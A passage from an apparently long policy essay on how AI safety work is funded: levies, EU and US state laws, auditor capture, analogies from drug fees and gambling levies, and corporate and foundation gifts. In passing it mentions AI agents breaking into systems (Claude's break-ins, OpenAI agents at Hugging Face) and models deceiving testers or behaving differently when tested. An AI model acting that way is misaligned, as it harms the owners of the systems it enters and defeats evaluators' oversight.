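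Left alone, the hypothetical developer from the section on donations spends 100 on safety, while the best amount for society is 200. If a government collects a levy of 60 from it and buys the same kind of tests, the developer still wants a total of only 100, so it cuts its own budget to 40. It now pays for all the safety work, as the polluter-pays principle requires, but nobody is safer. An order to spend 200 would halve the expected harm, but the regulator would have to know that 200 was the right figure. Orders therefore suit hazard remediation, while levies suit work that developers would never fund themselves. Most current proposals are about independent checking, which could fit either method.

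### What the laws make developers buy

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the text. A developer must test its model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer pays for all of this itself, but the Act lets it rely on its own testers. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

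Developers can sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that they comply. Signatories must also have independent evaluators test their models. They have to give these evaluators computing power, engineering help, access to a version of the model with few safeguards, and enough time, usually at least 20 business days. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, but they still choose the evaluators.

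A signatory can skip the outside tests if its new model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. Evaluators may often be hard to find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the specialised organisations that assess frontier AI safety have only a few hundred full-time staff between them. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code when the paper was written.

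American states have mostly required paperwork. According to a California Legislature analysis, California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. With each new model, they must describe their risk assessments and disclose whether outsiders took part, but they don't have to include any. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a developer could publish a plan to do "essentially nothing" about risks it considers unimportant, and then follow that plan.

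New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators first passed required companies to have reasonable safety protocols, but the final text is much closer to California's law. It also creates a state office that can oversee developers and charge them fees.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit of their catastrophic risk assessments every year from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an outside assessment every six months.

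California has also started to regulate AI verifiers and auditors. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) records that the governor approved the bill on 9 September 2026. Organisations can now apply to the state for official status as independent verifiers if they show expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029 and, as CIO Dive reports, sets standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law requires developers to hire a verifier or auditor, so those approved in California may find too few customers, whereas Europe has too few examiners to meet demand.

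| Law | What developers must do | Outside examiner | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Optional under the Act; the code adds one, with exemptions | Developer |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan; report on each new model | Optional | Developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53, and register with the state | Optional | Developer, including any fees for the state's office |
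| Illinois SB 315 | Have catastrophic risk assessments audited yearly from 2028 | Required | Developer |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing | State approves or registers examiners | Whoever hires the examiner |

These laws require developers to pay only for fixing hazards and for independent checks, not for shared research or public defences. SB 53 does provide for a public computing cluster that could help outside researchers, but only if the legislature funds it, in which case taxpayers would pay.

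### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force.

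The accord has some advantages over the laws. Meta signed it after staying out of the European code, and the companies could hire auditors well before the first Illinois audits. But the accord is only a promise, as was OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute, whereas a developer that skips an audit in Illinois breaks the law. The accord also collects no common fund for shared research or public defences. Kalkar and colleagues see it as an endorsement of self-regulation that could weaken independent verification.

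Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme in which governments authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. In return, certified developers would have some protection from lawsuits when customers misuse their models.

This gives developers a strong reason to join, but it weakens the pressure that liability puts on them. In the invented example, the developer wanted to spend 100 when it bore a quarter of the harm, but only 80 when its share fell to 16 percent. A certificate that removed that much liability would have to require more than 100 of spending before the public gained anything. The certifiers would also compete partly on cost, so the government would have to stop them from attracting developers with easier rules. Ball includes safeguards against this.

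### When a company hires its own examiner

Most of these laws use what economists and auditors call an "auditee pays" arrangement, in which the company under examination chooses and pays its examiner. The examiner usually wants to be hired again, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

Kalkar and colleagues compare developers paying their own auditors to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to judge the safety of securities the banks were selling. If one agency refused to give a security the top rating, the bank could try another. Investors relied on the ratings and bought securities backed by risky mortgages. Those securities lost much of their value when the housing market collapsed. Brundage and colleagues note that an examiner can also be unconsciously biased towards a paying client.

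The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire a private environmental auditor, and an experiment there tested a different arrangement. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors whom the plants chose and paid tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, when the real level was usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they examined reduced their pollution.

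This is the best evidence available for not letting AI developers choose their examiners, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool, because the researchers changed the payment, assignment and rechecking together. Rechecking is also easier in a factory, where a second inspector can measure the same chimney, than it is for an AI model, where two competent, honest evaluators might disagree about whether the model is hiding a dangerous capability.

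Brundage and colleagues list several other ways to pay AI auditors. Insurers could hire them, a regulator could run a pool, business customers in high-risk sectors could pay, or an industry body could collect a levy. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention because both would care more about getting an accurate result than about satisfying the developer. But they don't recommend any one option because there is so little evidence about which works. Other industries have tried several versions of a fee or levy.

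### Drug-review fees

Before 1992, taxpayers paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs, and companies and patients complained that reviews often took more than two years. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drugmakers now pay for much of the work and the agency commits to deadlines. In fiscal year 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million, and most prescription drugs already on the market carried a yearly fee of about $442,000 per drug. These fees raise more than $1 billion a year.

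American drug law requires a company to run clinical trials at its own expense and also to pay fees that fund the public experts who judge the results. A similar law for AI would have Anthropic test Claude and also pay for government staff to check the tests.

Congress tried to prevent the crowding out described earlier by letting the FDA collect the fees only if congressional funding for the agency stays above a set level. Legislators therefore can't simply replace public money with the companies' money. A small company can have the fee for its first application waived.

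Drugmakers can't choose an easier regulator than the FDA, and they pay the same fee whether or not it approves the drug. But the FDA depends on the income, and it negotiates its performance goals with the industry every five years. Drugmakers have used these talks to get faster reviews. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. The FDA disputed the analysis. If the finding is right, companies that pay for reviews can weaken them without influencing any particular decision. AI developers in a race would want quick reviews even more, so a government that charged them fees shouldn't let them negotiate the timetable.

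### The Health Effects Institute

Carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have jointly funded research on air pollution since 1980 through the Health Effects Institute in Boston. Each side provides half of the core budget, in recent years about $5 million a year. The carmakers divide their half roughly according to how many vehicles and engines they sell in the United States.

At the institute, one committee chooses and supervises studies and another reviews the results. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the committees work independently of each other and of the sponsors. The institute publishes its results whether or not they suit the sponsors.

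The best test of this arrangement came after Harvard researchers reported in 1993 that people in cities with more fine-particle pollution died earlier. Industry groups wanted the underlying data, some of which was confidential. Harvard gave the institute access, and an outside team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa repeated the analysis. In 2000 the team confirmed the main findings, which supported stricter limits on exhaust fumes. Carmakers would have found it hard to dismiss this result as their opponents' work because they had helped pay for the reanalysis.

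Shared research on AI could use the same structure. For example, a jointly funded institute could repeat a disputed study of whether models behave differently when they detect a test. This structure would work less well for judging a single product, because the sponsors would be paying for a verdict on one of themselves or a rival.

The institute's budget is also tiny, and its sponsors give voluntarily, so a carmaker that disliked the Krewski result could have stopped contributing. The government's half of the funding gives the institute some protection, but an American administration hostile to the research could withdraw that too.

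### Britain's gambling levy

Britain recently replaced voluntary donations from gambling companies with a levy. Companies previously had to contribute each year to research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm as a condition of their licence, but the rules set no amount, and some gave as little as £1. The largest companies gave much more, and had promised to raise their contributions to 1 percent of their gross gambling yield (the money they keep after paying out winnings) by 2023. GambleAware, the main gambling-harm charity, received just under £50 million in the year to March 2024.

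The donations were unpredictable and unfair to the more generous companies. They also made people distrust the work. In 2022 the National Health Service in England stopped taking the industry's money for its gambling clinics, partly because some patients were uncomfortable with treatment that gambling companies had funded.

The compulsory levy began in April 2025. Online gambling companies pay 1.1 percent of their gross yield, betting shops and casinos 0.5 percent, bingo halls and arcades 0.2 percent, and some smaller categories 0.1 percent. Half of the money goes to treatment, 30 percent to prevention and 20 percent to research. Public bodies decide how to spend it, and the industry has no vote.

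The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year, and the first payments came to nearly £120 million. This was more than twice GambleAware's income from the old system, although some companies had also given to other charities. The increase was small for a large online company that had kept its promise to give 1 percent, but very large for a company that had given £1.

GambleAware closed in March 2026 because public bodies had taken over its role, and the charities it supported had to seek funding from those bodies instead. The early results show only that a government can collect the money quickly and take control of it away from those who pay, and it is too soon to know whether fewer people suffer harm from gambling. A government that did the same in AI would need to keep funding existing research groups during the change, because a team that loses its funding for a year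 may not re-form.

### A pool for AI examiners

In November 2026 Kalkar and colleagues set out the most detailed plan yet for a pool in AI. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, scaled to their size and how complicated their systems were to assess. An oversight body would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would run the fund. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern it.

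When a system needed checking, qualified evaluators would submit plans for the work. The administrator would rule out any plan that lacked the right expertise, staff or security before comparing prices. If several evaluators were good enough, it could rotate the work among them. The developer could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or a gap in its skills, but couldn't choose a more lenient one. Evaluators would be paid as they completed agreed stages, and their pay would not depend on what they found.

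The fund would have five budgets. The first would pay for ordinary evaluations. The second would be a reserve for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the payers nor the original evaluator could block its use. The other three would cover shared methods and training for new evaluators, public reports, and the fund's running costs. The methods and training budget would pay for some shared research and might ease the shortage of evaluators, but none of the five would fund public defences.

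The plan deals well with the most obvious form of capture, in which the developer buys a favourable report. It is less clear how the plan would handle a developer that supplied much of the fund's income and lobbied legislators to lower the fees. Kalkar and colleagues' proposals to require payment in advance, hold reserves and have a public body approve the budget would help. They also want companies rather than users to bear the cost, but a company can pass the cost on to users by raising its prices unless competition stops it.

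Paying evaluators for following an approved plan can also discourage them from pursuing unexpected findings. Nobody planned to find Claude's break-ins, for example. Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator change its plan if it documented and justified the change, but an evaluator working for a fixed price might still ignore something odd that would take another month to investigate, so the reserve would need to pay for that month.

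Building these institutions, most of which don't exist, would also take years. A government could start with a simpler arrangement, which is another of their examples. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a bank or other financial firm, choose the reviewer and make the firm pay, much as the council did with the factory's laboratory tests in the earlier example. A similar power over AI developers would give them much less control over who examines them and wouldn't require a common fund, but the money would cover only checks on particular companies.

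Voluntary funds are weaker still. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts the company has removed, through a trust that began with $130 million to cover six years. Meta can't take that money back, but the board will eventually need more, and Meta decides whether to provide it.

### What a 0.1 percent levy would raise

Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. A levy of 0.1 percent on both companies' revenue would raise about $135 million a year.

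The revenue figures are uncertain. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the figures describe different months. A run rate scales a recent period's revenue up to a year, so it overstates the past year's income when sales are growing fast. Weeks before the Axios report, another report put OpenAI's rate at just over $40 billion. At that figure, the levy would raise $105 million. If the government charged companies on the previous year's audited revenue, as a tax office might prefer, it would collect far less at first. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out Google, Meta and every other developer.

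Even $105 million would exceed the combined yearly budgets of the British and American government institutes. At $600,000 per person, the 2023 survey's assumption for Anthropic's staff, $135 million would pay for 225 people. They could nearly double the number of specialists who do outside assessments, if the fund could find and train them. Brundage and colleagues reasonably argue that even a small levy could support a much larger auditing field.

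The levy would be a small expense for the companies. Anthropic's share would be $65 million, slightly more than it spent on compute every 32 hours in early 2026. At 1.1 percent, the rate for online gambling, the two companies would pay nearly $1.5 billion.

However, a levy that rises with revenue brings in the most money late, whereas Gan's compute model favours early safety work. A government that accepted this argument could charge a higher rate in the first few years, or borrow against future payments. It might also need to collect some of the levy in compute, since money can't always buy chips or access to the newest models.

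A flat rate also gives developers no reason to be careful, because a reckless company pays the same percentage as a cautious one. Compute permits, which Christoph suggests in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, would address this. A regulator would cap the compute available for the riskiest training runs and auction tradable permits. A developer with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run, and the auction money could fund auditors and other public goods, particularly in poorer countries.

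A company could save a lot of money under that system by becoming safer or by persuading an evaluator that it had, so evaluators would face more pressure than they would with a flat levy. Christoph also warns that developers might split a training run into pieces to stay below the threshold. A levy on revenue is cruder but much easier to collect.

### Tax credits, fixed shares and relabelled work

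Some proposals would leave the money with developers and try to change how they spend it. In the best known, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The money would cover interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities, and defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, so this is one of the few proposals to cover all four kinds of work.

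According to its published figures, Anthropic used 6 percent of its research compute for safety in its sample week, far below a third. To reach a third, it would have to increase that share more than fivefold or classify more of its existing work as safety.

If the law required a one-third share for safety, developers would be tempted to reclassify ordinary product work as safety work, because so much work serves both safety and sales. Engineers improve a model's reliability, for example, both because an unreliable model is dangerous and because customers complain. A developer could honestly claim a safety purpose for a great deal of product work, and an inspector would struggle to prove otherwise.

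The tax credit described earlier, for companies that raise their safety spending, creates the same temptation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* sets the rate at 25 percent. If the credit applies only to the increase, a developer that raised its spending from $400 million to $500 million would receive $25 million. It would receive nothing the following year if it stayed at $500 million, but if it went back to $400 million for a year and then up again, it could claim another $25 million. Measuring each increase against the highest earlier year would solve this, but not the problem of relabelled work. The credit would expire after ten years, which would at least force Congress to review what it had paid for.

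The credit also moves part of the cost from developers to taxpayers. This is hard to reconcile with the OECD's advice against subsidising polluters, at least when the work fixes the developer's own product. The credit is easier to defend for shared research, and the proposal requires companies to publish their findings, with exceptions for security.

TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* summarises a plan by two law professors, Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel. The plan includes tax credits for safety research and for customers who buy safe AI, and escalating tax penalties for companies that don't comply. The penalty money would pay for public safety research. The penalties would discourage bad behaviour, but they are an unreliable way to fund research because they would raise nothing if every developer complied. A government that wanted both would do better to fund the research with a levy and keep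 the penalties as a deterrent.

A levy on revenue largely avoids the argument over what counts as safety, because the developer owes the same amount however it labels its work. Disputes would remain over what counts as AI revenue, especially at a company like Google that adds AI to products it already sells, but accountants have far more experience measuring revenue than safety. For work that has to happen inside the company, compliance is harder to fake when the developer is ordered to complete a specific task, such as a test with records, than when it must spend a percentage of its budget on safety.

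### Small developers and companies that might leave

An audit can cost almost as much for a small developer as for a large one. A $2 million audit equals 0.003 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $65 billion, but 40 percent for a start-up that brings in $5 million. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some start-ups might decide not to launch a product at all. Companies also complained about the cost of regulation in 2023, when Bengio, Hinton and others published their proposal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, replied that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies, according to Insurance Journal.

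Most of the laws already exempt or help small companies. SB 53's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and a $2 million audit would be 0.4 percent of that. Under the European code, smaller signatories can ask the EU's AI Office for support with outside evaluations. A percentage levy would be smaller for smaller companies, since 0.1 percent of $5 million is $5,000. The pooled money could also pay for audits that small developers couldn't afford.

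But a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its model is. A developer that releases a powerful model's weights for free may earn almost nothing from it, and so would owe no levy and fall below California's threshold. A threshold based on compute would cover that developer, but Brundage and colleagues point out that early rules counted the compute used in the first stage of training, and later stages have since become more important. A law could use revenue to decide how much a company pays and a model's abilities to decide whether the model needs testing. A developer with little money and a dangerous model would then have to get the model tested, and the pool would cover most of the cost.

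Developers might also move to avoid paying, though whether that works depends largely on what the government charges for. If a state taxed research done within its borders, a developer could move researchers or training runs elsewhere. But moving wouldn't exempt it from a levy on sales to local customers. Many online gambling companies that serve British customers are based in Gibraltar or Malta, and they still need a British licence and owe the levy. The EU's AI Act likewise applies to foreign developers that put models on the European market.

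A developer could withdraw from the market instead. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the European Union and blamed unpredictable regulation. A company is unlikely to abandon a large market over a levy of 0.1 percent of its revenue there, but it might delay a release if audits took months or exposed its secrets. Customers can leave too. Gambling companies warn that higher costs push gamblers towards unlicensed websites, and AI users can download a free model from a developer beyond the reach of local regulators. A low levy gives users little reason to switch, but they could have good reason if a requirement greatly delayed approved models.

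## Company gifts and their effect on research

A company that makes a gift, unlike one that owes a levy, chooses how much to pay and what the money buys, and it can stop whenever it likes. Before Britain introduced its gambling levy, contributions were voluntary, and some companies gave only £1.

Suppose a developer gives a university laboratory $2 million a year to study whether models deceive the people who test them. In the third year, the laboratory finds that the developer's own model deceives its testers. The developer may welcome the news, because it can now fix the problem. But it can also let the grant lapse, or offer the same money for work on a less awkward subject, without breaking any rule. The laboratory's director, who has salaries to pay, knows from the start that the developer can do this.

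Gifts are still useful for funding speculative alignment research. Nobody knows which ideas will turn out to matter, so no law could require companies to fund the right ones, but a company can fund one now and see what happens. How much control the company keeps after giving the money depends on the arrangement, and AI developers have tried several.

### The Alignment Project

On 19 February 2026 OpenAI promised $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund the UK AI Security Institute created for alignment research outside the big companies, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI's contribution, about £5.6 million, was roughly a fifth of the fund's total of more than £27 million. The rest came from public bodies, charities and other companies. Projects usually receive between £50,000 and £1 million, so OpenAI's share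 could pay for roughly six to a hundred of them. Some researchers also get computing time and expert advice.

The institute runs the selection process, and experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals when OpenAI joined. OpenAI writes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money doesn't create a new selection process or influence the existing one, and only lets the institute fund more of the proposals that had passed review.

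That is believable, since the institute had chosen the subjects before OpenAI offered the money. But Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, was on the expert advisory board that the fund named when it opened in 2025. The institute also tests OpenAI's models, and an agency that hopes for a company's money has a reason to test its models leniently. However, the £5.6 million is small beside the institute's annual budget of £66 million, and it goes to outside researchers, not to the people who run the tests. OpenAI's main remaining power is to decline to give again.

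The gift probably adds to the total amount of research. OpenAI argues that companies like itself are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, but have no advantage in many other kinds of research. The fund supports fields such as complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, and OpenAI wants some of this work to be useful even if today's main methods stop working. OpenAI is unlikely to have planned to hire complexity theorists and then dropped the plan because of the gift.

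The sum is small for OpenAI. Even at the lower estimate of its revenue, the company takes in $7.5 million in under two hours.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as two charitable foundations (McGovern and Packard), the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund was meant mainly to pay for better ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities. Its advisory committee was to include independent experts, company experts and people with grantmaking experience.

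An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, first administered the money. Meridian then closed, and the Forum took over the fund in 2025. In December 2025 the Forum announced roughly $5 million for 11 projects, on subjects including biosecurity, cybersecurity and the testing of AI agents. That was about half of the fund's original money, so it needs new contributions to pay for many more rounds of that size.

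The change of administrator matters because staff at Meridian worked for a separate organisation with other clients, whereas the Forum works for the companies whose models the grantees may criticise. Outside advisers can still protect the choice of projects, but they advise a body that the developers fund and govern.

At least part of OpenAI's contribution to this fund was charitable money. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that OpenAI's nonprofit gave $1 million to an AI safety fund at Meridian in 2024. The nonprofit also paid for outside research on "superalignment", the topic studied by the team that OpenAI had promised 20 percent of its compute. The grants database Kindora lists 14 superalignment grants, worth about $4.9 million, to universities and to EleutherAI. These and the other grants in that batch total $7,610,333,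 exactly the amount of grants on the nonprofit's 2024 tax return, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*.

According to the same return, the nonprofit received only $4,433 in contributions that year, while its total assets fell from $22.7 million to $14.7 million, so it was spending its savings. The nonprofit, not the company, paid for the grants. OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team in the same year, but the grants didn't necessarily replace the team's work, because OpenAI had announced the grant programme before the team ended.

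### How OpenAI's shares become grants

The nonprofit became much richer in October 2025, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. In exchange for its earlier rights over the business, it received about 26 percent of the shares, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation will receive more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone.

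The foundation started that year with about $14 million. By the end of the year it held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

A laboratory can't pay its staff in OpenAI shares, so the foundation has to turn some of its wealth into cash. It can sell shares to investors, borrow against them or wait for dividends. Selling $1 billion of shares would take about 0.7 percent of its equity at the end-of-2025 price. The foundation would keep control of the company, because that control comes from a special class of stock with the power to appoint directors.

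The foundation has made several promises about how fast it will spend:

| Date | Announcement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $25 billion, with no time frame | Curing diseases and AI resilience |
| March 2026 | At least $1 billion over the next year | Disease, jobs, AI resilience and communities |
| June 2026 | More than $130 million in grants close to final | AI resilience only |
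| October 2026 | $50 million to 163 nonprofits | Community services, arts and local journalism |

"AI resilience" is the foundation's name for preparing society for the risks of AI. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the programme. His *Resilience in the age of AI* divides it into defences against engineered pandemics, cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The biosecurity and cyber grants would pay for public defences. The model safety grants are for independent evaluators, ways to verify that companies deploy models safely, and shared research in alignment science.

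The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). It has reached its target for the year in approvals but not yet in payments.

Most of that billion may have nothing to do with AI safety. The total includes medical research, for which the OpenAI Foundation announced its first $100 million in April. In June Zaremba wrote that details of the resilience grants would follow soon, but on 1 October his essay was still the latest item on resilience on the foundation's website.

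Critics want the foundation to move faster. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, notes that $1 billion is less than 1 percent of the foundation's assets. A private foundation would have to spend about 5 percent a year, which on assets of $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. At $1 billion a year, the promised $25 billion would take 25 years to spend, although OpenAI's leaders expect extremely capable AI much sooner. But the foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and spending eight times as much in its first year could have wasted a lot of money. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* quotes Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, as saying that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

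Owning so much of OpenAI also gives the foundation a financial interest in the results of the research it funds. If a grantee discovered something that reduced OpenAI's value by 1 percent, the foundation would lose about $1.4 billion on its equity, more than it planned to give away in a year. A charity with the same money in government bonds would lose nothing. The foundation could reduce this conflict of interest by selling more of its shares and investing elsewhere, though it would miss any later rise in the price of the shares it sold.

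The overlap between the two boards makes this harder to manage. In its September review, Not For Private Gain found that every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to have a second foundation-only director within a year of the restructuring. On 9 September the foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, was joining its board. His appointment meets the requirement if he stays off the company's board, but the directors who sit on both boards could still outvote him and Kolter every time.

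### A billion dollars of access

On 3 September 2026, the day it unveiled GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI offered $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber tools, along with training and technical help, to organisations that run essential services. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, the scheme starts with American water utilities, electric grid operators, community banks, state and local governments, and nonprofits.

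A billion dollars of access may cost OpenAI less than a billion dollars in cash. Suppose a water utility receives tools with a list price of $100,000 that cost OpenAI $40,000 to run. If the utility would never have bought them, the gift costs OpenAI $40,000. If OpenAI is short of chips and has to turn away a paying customer, the gift costs it closer to $100,000. If the utility would have paid full price anyway, OpenAI loses that sale. To work out what the programme costs, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI values the access and what the recipients would otherwise have done.

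The utility may also have more urgent needs, such as replacing a twenty-year-old control system or finding someone to install repairs on a Sunday night. It could spend $100,000 in cash on either, whereas $100,000 of access to OpenAI's tools helps it find security holes faster and, with OpenAI's training, repair some of them. The gift is also partly marketing, because the utility may keep using the tools at full price when the subsidy ends.

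By contrast, the foundation's community grants let recipients use any company's AI tools or none (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). That is better for a grantee with its own ideas about what it needs. The advantage of the access programme is that the company pays for it, which fits the polluter-pays principle. A foundation grant to the same water utility would leave the cost with a charity.

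### Who bears the cost when the foundation pays

OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation are easy to confuse because of their names. Suppose the company needs to spend $100 million on testing its own models. If the company pays, all its shareholders bear the cost in proportion to their shares. The foundation, with about 26 percent, bears $26 million, and the other shareholders bear $74 million. If the foundation instead sells $100 million of its shares to pay for the tests, it bears the whole cost. Leaving taxes aside, this saves the other shareholders $74 million and leaves the foundation with $74 million less to spend on everyone else.

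Not For Private Gain worries that something like this has already happened on a smaller scale. In June 2026 the foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing from their ordinary company funds. If OpenAI would otherwise have done the same, the foundation's gift saved the company money. Nobody outside OpenAI, including the group, can show that it would have.

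American tax law generally bars a private foundation from self-dealing, which means using its assets to benefit insiders such as its managers and large donors. Treasury regulations under section 4941 of the tax code ordinarily treat any grant that meets an insider's legal obligation as self-dealing. For example, suppose a donor signs a binding promise to give a university $1 million, and his foundation then pays it. The university can do as much good with the money as if the donor had paid, but the foundation has paid his debt. The donor owes a tax of 10 percent of the amount for each year until he corrects the violation, and 200 percent if he doesn't.

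This is close to the argument that a gift to the public shouldn't settle a developer's debt. In AI, it would stop a company's private foundation from paying for a study that a court had ordered the company to fund.

But the rule doesn't apply to OpenAI, because the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity despite its name. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* explains that this status also exempts it from the 5 percent payout requirement. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* concludes that it is still a public charity, although some commentators thought the 2025 restructuring had turned it into a private foundation.

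Even if the foundation were private, the rule might not apply. The company would have to count as an insider, which isn't obvious when it's the foundation that owns shares in the company. The company would also need to have a legal duty to do the work. A moral duty to pay for interpretability research wouldn't count, but a test required by the EU's AI Act could.

Public charities face looser limits. They may serve private interests only incidentally, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Example Is Lesson for Nonprofit Tandem Entity Formation* describes strict limits on what they pay their insiders. If the OpenAI Foundation paid for a test the company was legally required to run, its directors could argue that the test protected the public and only incidentally helped the company. A state attorney general could challenge the payment in court, but only after learning of it. A ban on paying for the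 company's legal obligations would be easier to enforce, and the foundation could adopt one voluntarily.

Anthropic may soon face the same question, because it plans to put 5 percent of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. That stake is worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of its stock market debut. If the fund is a private foundation, the self-dealing rule would apply, because Anthropic would be a large enough donor to count as an insider. The founders and employees also plan to give away shares of their own, but those are personal gifts rather than company gifts.

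### Grants in areas where people are suing

Some of the foundation's grant areas overlap with complaints against the company, most clearly those involving young people. The Raines and several state attorneys general are suing over ChatGPT's effects on young people, and the foundation plans to fund independent research on how AI affects children's relationships, learning and development. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), the $1 billion plan will also address AI's effects on mental health, especially children's.

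The foundation's other resilience areas relate more to incidents than to injury suits. It funds cyber defence and research on keeping models under control, both of which are relevant to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Its biosecurity grants don't correspond to any of the injury suits described earlier.

This overlap is partly innocent. A foundation that wants to reduce the harms of AI will naturally study the ones people complain about, and it would be strange to leave out harms to children because the company had been sued over them. Good research could also help the families suing the company, whose lawyers could cite it as Borel's lawyers cited studies of asbestos.

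The problem arises when the foundation pays for work on ChatGPT itself. A survey of how teenagers use chatbots from many companies is shared research, but testing whether ChatGPT responds safely to a suicidal teenager is hazard remediation, which the company should pay for. OpenAI has also agreed with the attorneys general to keep reducing risks to teenagers, so a foundation grant for that work would come close to paying for the company's legal obligation. Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, writes that the children's programme will help identify the right safeguards for young users. Whether that saves the company money depends on who then builds and tests them.

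A company facing a lawsuit can also defend itself by citing millions of dollars in child safety grants as evidence that it cares, even if the grants did not change the product. Lighter blame could then lead it to spend less of its own money on safety, as in the earlier model.

### Whether sponsors change the findings

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine, where researchers can compare thousands of studies with different funders. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviews 75 papers that made such comparisons for drugs and medical devices. It was written for Cochrane, a network that summarises medical evidence.

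| What they compared | Ratio, company-sponsored to other studies | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results favourable on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Results favourable on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions favourable overall | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

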